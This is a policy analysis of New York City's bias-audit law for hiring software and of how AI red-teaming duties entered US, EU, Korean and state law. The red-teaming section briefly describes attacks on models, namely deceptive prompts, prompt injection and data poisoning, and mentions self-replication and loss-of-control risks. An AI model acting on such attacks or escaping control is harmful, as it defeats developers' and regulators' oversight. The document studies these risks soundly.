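The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law left the details of the audit to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on 5 July.

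The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the tool's developer, but needs no particular qualification.

The first formula applies to tools that select people or sort them into classes:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects / all people in the group

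The second applies to tools that give each person a score:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / all people in the group

In both cases, the auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

The department's first draft, in September 2022, compared the groups' average scores. Switching to the median was an improvement, because a ratio of averages depends on the scale. Average scores of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.80, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.93 without changing anyone's rank. With the median, however, the impact ratio is zero divided by zero if a tool gives its top score to more than half the applicants, because nobody can then score above the median.

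Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. But a ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not on its share of the total. An auditor may leave out a group of 900 among 50,000 applicants, which is large enough for a fairly precise ratio, but must include a group of 10 among 500, which is too small for one.

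The audit must use data from real use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rules do not define, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from.

Pooling helps with small samples but can hide what happens at a single firm. Suppose one employer's tool selects 40 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women, a ratio of 0.60. A larger employer uses the same tool for different jobs and selects 400 of 800 men and 200 of 400 women. The pooled figures are 440 of 880 men and 212 of 440 women, a ratio of 0.96, which the first employer may publish as its own audit result. The federal Guidelines also allow evidence from elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small, but only if the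 other employer used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. New York's rules do not include that condition.

The city therefore kept the ratio from the 1970s but dropped most of what surrounded it. The rules set no pass mark, at 0.80 or any other value, and the department confirms in its published FAQ that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer with a low ratio also does not have to show that the tool is relevant to the job. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to invoke them.

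### When one person decides the result

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 8 of 20 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.80. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the women's rate would be 35% and the ratio 0.70. If it had selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. A single applicant can therefore change the conclusion someone reaches about the tool under the federal rule of thumb.

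We can judge how serious this is by comparing the four-fifths rule with the fuel-tank rule's 95% chance of detection and 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the tool selects exactly half the men. A fair tool also gives each woman a 50% chance of being selected, while a biased tool gives her a 35% chance, for a true ratio of 0.70.

| Women in the sample | Chance that the fair tool shows a ratio below 0.80 | Chance that the biased tool shows a ratio below 0.80 |
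|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 60% |
| 50 | 6% | 73% |
| 100 | 2% | 83% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 92% |

With 20 women, the rule misses the biased tool 40% of the time. Even with 200, its detection rate is lower than the law requires for a leaking tank. The table also slightly overstates how well the rule works, because in a real sample the men's rate would vary by chance too.

Splitting applicants into more groups creates a different problem. Federal reporting forms use seven race and ethnicity categories, which make fourteen groups when combined with sex. If each group has 100 applicants and the tool gives everyone the same 50% chance of selection, luck alone will typically produce a selection rate of about 58% in the most successful group and 42% in the least successful. The lowest impact ratio in the published table will then be around 0.71. A reader who uses 0.80 as the threshold would suspect a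 tool that treats everyone identically.

This was all known before 2021. Irwin Greenberg and Anthony Boardman had analysed the rule's error rates in separate papers in *Management Science* in 1979, and the federal agencies' example of 3 men and 1 woman dates from the same year. New York's rules require the employer to publish the number of applicants in each group, but not a significance test or a margin of error. A reader with some statistical training can use the applicant numbers to work out how reliable a ratio is, but most job applicants will not.

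### When the median hides the result

Larger samples do not help if the audit measures the wrong part of the hiring process. If a tool scores two groups of 500 applicants each, and 250 people in each group score above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0.

The employer interviews only the top tenth, or 100 people. Of these, 75 come from the first group and 25 from the second. The first group's interview rate is 75 / 500, or 15%, and the second group's is 25 / 500, or 5%. At the employer's cutoff, the ratio of the two rates is 0.33.

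This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, the first group's spread has to be about 1.6 times the second's to produce these figures. A tool might create this difference if, for example, it has less information about applicants in the second group and gives middling scores when information is limited.

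The published ratio can also overstate the disparity in an employer's decisions. If 300 of 500 people in one group and 200 of 500 in the other score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67. But an employer that uses the tool only to reject the bottom tenth might turn away 40 people from the first group and 60 from the second. The selection rates would then be 92% and 88%, for a ratio of 0.96.

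The scoring rate has a construct validity problem. People will take it as a measure of how the tool affects each group's chances of getting the job, but it measures how often members of each group score in the upper half of a ranking. Those are the same only if the employer sets its cutoff at the median, and an employer with hundreds of applicants for a few places will set it much higher.

### What the audit leaves out

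The law requires the audit to cover only the sex, race and ethnicity categories that large employers report to the EEOC each year. The audit need not cover age or disability, although federal and city law prohibit discrimination on both grounds. A tool could mark down everyone who graduated before 1995, or misread the speech of applicants with a stammer, and still have impact ratios of 1.0. Lawmakers chose this narrower scope after the first version of the bill, in 2020, defined the audit as an assessment of whether the tool was likely to comply with employment discrimination law in general.

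Bias against disabled applicants is hard to measure with a ratio. Disabilities differ so much that an average across all disabled applicants could look fine even if the tool excluded nearly everyone with one condition. Many applicants would also rather not disclose a disability. Age bias would be easier to measure, since employers often know or can estimate applicants' ages.

The law defines its categories by citing the federal regulation behind the EEOC's annual report. When the law was written in 2021, that report had existed since the 1960s. The EEOC now plans to abolish the report, according to Seyfarth. If it does, the city's definition will refer to a repealed regulation, and the city or a court will have to decide whether the old categories still apply.

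Most importantly, New York's audit does not test whether the tool works. Software that picked applicants by lottery would do very well in the audit, because in a large enough sample every group would have nearly the same selection rate. A tool that accurately predicted job performance might do worse. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. Because the audit does not address that question, a rejected applicant can learn from it how the tool treated groups of people but not whether there was any good reason to reject them.

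### The case for a simple number

Supporters of the law can reasonably reply that the alternative in 2021 was no published information. Applicants often did not know that software had scored them, and neither they nor the city could see the results by race or sex. A full validation study is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to a long list of items, which gives an idea of how much a city would have had to demand and check to require a study for every tool. Calculating an impact ratio takes only a spreadsheet and data on applicants' sex and race. The ratio can also be the first step towards a lawsuit or an investigation in which the employer would have to justify the tool.

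A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* finds it ironic that the EEOC wants to stop collecting data on race and sex in the workforce, because the data can help the employer as well as the plaintiff in a discrimination case.

The lack of a pass mark even has some advantages. A legal threshold of 0.80 would have turned a rough guide into a definition, which the federal agencies warned against in 1979. It would also have given employers a reason to adjust scores by race until the ratio reached 0.80, a practice that worries the Justice Department.

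This defence is fairly strong for tools that select people directly, as long as the groups are large and the data come from the employer's own applicants, because the published ratio then describes what happened to real candidates. It is much weaker for tools that produce scores. An employer that interviews the top tenth can publish a ratio of 1.0 while one group gets three times as many interviews as the other, which would leave applicants who read the audit worse informed than if they had not seen it. The auditor already has every applicant's score and could calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off with little extra work.

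## What employers did once the bias audit was compulsory

New York's City Council made bias audits compulsory before anyone had defined them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) later called the audit "a novel and, at the time, undefined concept". Mayuga was then head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the audit formulas and enforces the law. The department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and the city gave it no new money for the work.

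### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as job applicants would, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list that included recent employers of Cornell graduates and large providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

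Researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling candidates about a tool from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Graduate employers may differ from those that hire warehouse or shop staff.

The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, so two employers can buy the same software and only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters use the scores, so they cannot tell which employers needed one.

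When the students found no published audit, the employer might not have been using such a tool, might not have known about the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might also have been waiting for an auditor or have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or the students might have missed the page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which investigators can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

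The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80, or about 2% (the paper also gives a figure of 4%). But employers with bad results had a strong reason to keep them private. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relies on a published ratio could cost far more.

Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below 0.80. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report before their study began. The report had two low ratios, and the employer did not reply when they asked about it.

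Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a low ratio. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish, but only 5 of the 50 with bad results do, 11% of published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all audits.

### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. Eleven firms carried out the audits, and two of them, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, each wrote a fifth of the reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers had replaced the old audit with a new one online. An employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every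 year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and in the rest the source was unclear. In at least one case the auditor produced the test data with a random-number function. The tool had no part in producing those scores, so they are not evidence of how it performs.

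The real data had large gaps. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had if all the missing applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = people selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

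highest rate = (people selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

For example, a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 200 of 400 women, and the sex of another 200 applicants is unknown. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.0. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 200 / 600, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.33.

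On this basis, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.80. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. If the missing applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure drops to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range with data they probably already have. They may not know the missing applicants' sex, but they can count how many of them the tool selected. If it selected 100 of the 200 in the example, at most 100 could be rejected women. With the men's selection rate still at 50%, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants are missing, but not how many of those the tool selected.

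Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. The 2% in the earlier study is a share of ratios rather than audits, so the two studies may disagree much less than they appear to. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, the chance that an audit with all 23 contains at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.977²³, or about 41%.

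The 53% is also hard to interpret as a measure of bias. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. The groups in those comparisons are smaller, so chance matters more. But chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

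Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. The law requires them to compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1. Auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same data, which is a reliability problem.

### How the city checked

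The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. It adds that the department had not used its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

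The Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and learned nothing about those that had not published an audit.

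The department relied on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in two years (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's public hotline, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but two complaints are poor evidence either way when most test calls failed to reach the department. An applicant who never received a notice would also have no reason to call.

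The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

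The city has since given the department more staff and a more aggressive leader, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. The department's authorised headcount rose from 484 in the preliminary budget he presented in March (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*) to 561 in the version he presented in May. Both times, he listed many enforcement actions over issues such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, but none under the hiring law.

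In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. It is now considering a bill for an AI office with its own complaint portal. None of these steps changes how auditors calculate the ratios.

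### Symbols, reassurance and lawsuits

One well-known theory of how organisations respond to duties like this one comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law. She studied how American employers reacted to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without saying what compliance looked like. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues found that this deference grew between 1965 and 1999 in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions.

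New York's experience fits part of this theory. The law was vague about which tools it covered, and employers decided for themselves, mostly in their own favour. The department then accepted nearly all the published audits it reviewed, much as the judges Edelman studied had accepted grievance procedures. But most New York employers published nothing, unlike the employers in Edelman's work, who built visible structures. This is probably because a grievance procedure helps an employer in court, whereas an audit produces numbers that a plaintiff can use. The theory's claim about courts is still untested in New York, since neither research team reports a court accepting one of these audits as proof of fair hiring.

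Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits spread because they reassure people who can't check something for themselves, even when nobody knows how well the audits work. There was plenty of such reassurance in New York. Gerchick and colleagues quote a 2023 headline saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

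Power's theory is less successful at explaining why there were so few audits. If their main use were to reassure, more employers should have wanted one to show. The legal risks explain the low number better, because an employer that didn't publish an audit was very unlikely to be fined, while publishing a bad ratio could lead to a lawsuit. An employer's lawyer might advise against publishing for these reasons alone, whether or not either theory is right.

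### If every employer had complied

Better enforcement could produce more audits, catch auditors who calculate ratios wrongly, and make employers post their results where applicants can find them. It would do less about employers that decide the law does not cover them, because the definition of a covered tool leaves that decision to them.

An employer that fully complied could still publish figures pooled from other companies, omit its smallest groups, and report a scoring rate based on the median when it interviews only the top tenth. The ratios would also exclude applicants who decline to state their race. These are flaws in the measure, and stricter enforcement could make them worse by leading more employers to publish reassuring numbers.

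Employers that saw no reason to publish an audit would not have published one under a better formula either, so the low publication rate is not evidence against the impact ratio. The ratio's flaws also do not excuse the misrouted calls.

The law may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using screening software for jobs in New York City, and they think the law may be most useful in making employers discuss what their software does and whether they need it. Nobody knows whether this has reduced discrimination. There is no reliable count of the employers that use the software, and applicants it no longer screens may face a biased recruiter instead.

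### What other states kept

Later state laws have mostly kept New York's notice requirement and dropped its published audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to tell employees when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The law does not require an audit, and the state has postponed the rules that would specify what the notices must contain. Because the law prohibits discriminatory effects, an employer cannot comply merely by publishing a bad audit result, as it can in New York.

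New Jersey's civil rights agency took a similar approach in its January 2025 guidance. It said the state's existing discrimination law applies to automated tools, including those an employer buys from a vendor.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was closer to New York's law. It required a yearly impact assessment of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, but let employers write the assessment themselves and keep it private. It also presumed that employers that followed the required steps had taken reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, before any employer had to comply.

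Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no audit. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so an optional test could become a normal part of an employer's defence.

California has had a similar provision since October 2025, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of duties for employers there. The state's rules do not require an audit either, but they make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination case, including the quality of the testing, how recent it was, what it found and what the employer did about the results. A judge who considers these factors would have to ask whether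 the test was any good. The judges in Edelman's sample often did not ask this, and a judge who checks only that the employer ran a test could accept an audit of random numbers.

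## AI red teaming: how a loosely defined practice entered law

New York's hiring law at least specifies a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat. Laws on AI red teaming mostly require a developer to attack its own model, or to report on having done so. They don't specify how hard the developer must try or what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

### From war games to chatbots

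In Cold War exercises, American planners called their own side blue and the Soviet side red. The red team had to think and act like the Soviets so that commanders could see how a plan held up against an opponent who fought back. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for exercises such as the threat-led tests that the EU requires of large financial firms. In these tests, a red team imitates a likely attacker and the firm's staff try to stop it.

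When AI developers adopted the term, they dropped the defenders and usually the particular enemy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes testers writing prompts to manipulate a model. They may overwhelm it with complex text, pretend to have a harmless reason for a dangerous request, or insert malicious code. They may be looking for misinformation, graphic images, copyrighted text or discrimination.

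By October 2023 the term "AI red teaming" covered any programme that let users find out which prompts produce bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*. That August, thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference had tried to make chatbots reveal credit card details or explain how to stalk someone. The White House and several technology companies backed the event.

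The term can therefore describe a conference visitor with a laptop for 50 minutes, a virologist who questions a model for weeks, and a program that generates thousands of hostile prompts. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that red teaming is defined by its adversarial method, not by the property it measures. While a tightness test for fuel tanks always checks for leaks, a red team may look for racist answers, security flaws or help with building a weapon, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

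### The pledges and the executive order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the US government that they would carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Independent experts would do part of the testing, which would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society. The longer text of the pledges called this red-teaming. The companies did not promise to do a minimum amount of testing or to hold back a model that did badly.

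The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden issued on 30 October, defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weaknesses in an AI system. It says that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so the definition does not strictly require an adversary. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and "limitations", which covers nearly anything a model does badly, so almost any organised test would qualify as red teaming.

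The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for these tests. But it gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

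Companies therefore had to report on red teaming about six months before NIST was due to explain how to do it. In the meantime, they had to include the results of any red teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

- help for non-state groups that want biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

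IAPP interpreted the order as requiring companies to red team, but the text only weakly supports this. The order is written as if companies will run tests based on NIST's guidance, but it never requires them to. During the first six months, a company had no results to report if it had tested nothing, and more thorough testing would have given it more problems to disclose.

There is a good case for asking for reports first. Officials could have learned what developers were doing about biological weapons while NIST was still writing its guidance, and a reporting rule is easier to change than a compulsory method. But the reports would have been hard to compare because each company chose its own tests. For the fuel-tank rule, by contrast, EPA had first compared the available methods against a single standard.

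*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The reporting duty ended with it, but the voluntary guidance remained in place. NIST had already published a risk profile for generative AI that recommends red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data.

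State legislators also reused parts of the federal approach. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allowed a company to rely on "adversarial testing or red teaming" in its defence. California reused the federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The European Union went further and required the test itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through the EU market. Their providers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

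It is hard for an evaluation protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires. A protocol becomes standardised once many people agree to carry it out in the same way, which takes years, while the state of the art in AI changes within months. In 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still found virtually no established standards of best practice in the field, so Article 55 required providers to follow protocols that largely did not exist.

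A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of providers that Article 55 covers. These providers don't have to sign, but those that don't must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

The Code lists red teaming as one of several methods. Others include sets of questions, practical tasks for the model, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Providers have to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

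The Code also addresses the validity of evaluations, which should be free of methodological errors, informative about how the model behaves outside the test, and reproducible. Neither the card industry's standard nor New York's hiring rules have comparable requirements. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider can follow it without knowing what share of dangerous behaviours its red team would find. Each provider also decides which levels of risk are acceptable and justifies its choice.

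The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless a provider cannot find qualified ones or its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough. Schwab and colleagues conclude that even the EU does not require a third party.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Access to the models could matter most for the quality of the tests, because the AI Office could run its own evaluation and compare the findings with the provider's to see how much each had missed, as can be done with the lists of two penetration testers.

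The EU AI Office has few people to evaluate AI models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

The AI Office has started cautiously. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of this settles how much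 adversarial testing is enough. When the AI Office first rejects a provider's tests as inadequate, other providers will probably learn more from its reasons than from the wording of Article 55.

### Duties to test and duties to disclose

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Schwab and colleagues note that the act does not name any catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons.

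The paper is inconsistent about whether the act requires an evaluation. Its discussion of evaluation counts Article 30 as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model, but its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. The inconsistency may come from the wording of Article 30, which requires companies only to endeavour to have high-impact AI verified or certified before they offer it. The article is part of a binding statute, but a company could comply by trying and failing. In practice, the act requires a risk assessment and lets the company choose how to carry it out.

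California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise those assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also follow their own framework, so a promise to red team becomes enforceable once published, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

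California had nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. This rule was meant to let others check whether the tests were reliable, and it would not have tied the law to any particular test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such rule. The act takes effect in January 2027.

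Congress may override both states. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would temporarily displace some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and would require third-party audits, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). EY thought Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

### A classified benchmark in Washington

The federal government has meanwhile started to test models itself. EY reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order giving the intelligence and security agencies the leading role.

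The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

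The order does not mention red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, so it can supply a named property (here, cyber capability) and a threshold, both of which the earlier texts lacked. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, praises the order for this reason and describes a benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

That praise is premature, because nobody outside the government can check whether the benchmark does this. There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since developers could train their models on published tasks and some tasks might help attackers. But the government could publish how often repeated runs of the benchmark give the same result, or how well its scores predict what a model can do against real systems, without revealing the tasks.

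The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

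Protect Democracy, the non-profit that published *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued for records of the administration's AI evaluation framework, including the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the government released 132 pages that revealed very little. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit.

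The public may also be losing an older source of information. In June the Trump administration reportedly told a body affiliated with the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

Critics also doubt that the testing is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for almost three weeks. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners and said the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could ignore what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but it accepts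 that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If developers believe that refusing the tests is dangerous, a secret benchmark can work much like a legal requirement. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors but does not make the benchmark public.

### Few binding duties

Of the main texts, only Article 55 plainly requires a developer to run an adversarial test.

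| Text | What it asks for | Must a developer test? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges, July 2023 | "Internal and external security testing" | Only because it promised to | Voluntary |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports of red-team results | Not expressly | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation by "standardised protocols", with adversarial testing | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
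| South Korea's Framework Act | Risk assessment, and an effort to obtain certification | It must assess risks, by its own method | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and summaries of assessments | Only as its own framework provides | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure close to California's | Only as its own framework provides | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Access for a classified cyber benchmark | No | Framework final but unpublished |

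Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in laws, bills, strategies and guidance on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil but not the United States or China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on evaluation, 136 in all. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model. These were the EU's Article 55 and South Korea's Article 30, though only one may qualify if a duty to try does not count.

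Ninety of the provisions let organisations assess themselves, and 30 allowed an independent third party to do the assessment. The provisions named sixteen kinds of check, from safety testing to certification. The great majority of those that named safety testing did not specify a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. Only two provisions mentioned human uplift testing, the one check of the sixteen that measures what a model adds to what people could already do.

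These counts cover legal texts and don't measure how much testing companies do. They also depend on how finely each government divides its documents. The state of New South Wales alone accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions. Advice can also carry more weight than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

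### Why lawmakers chose red teaming

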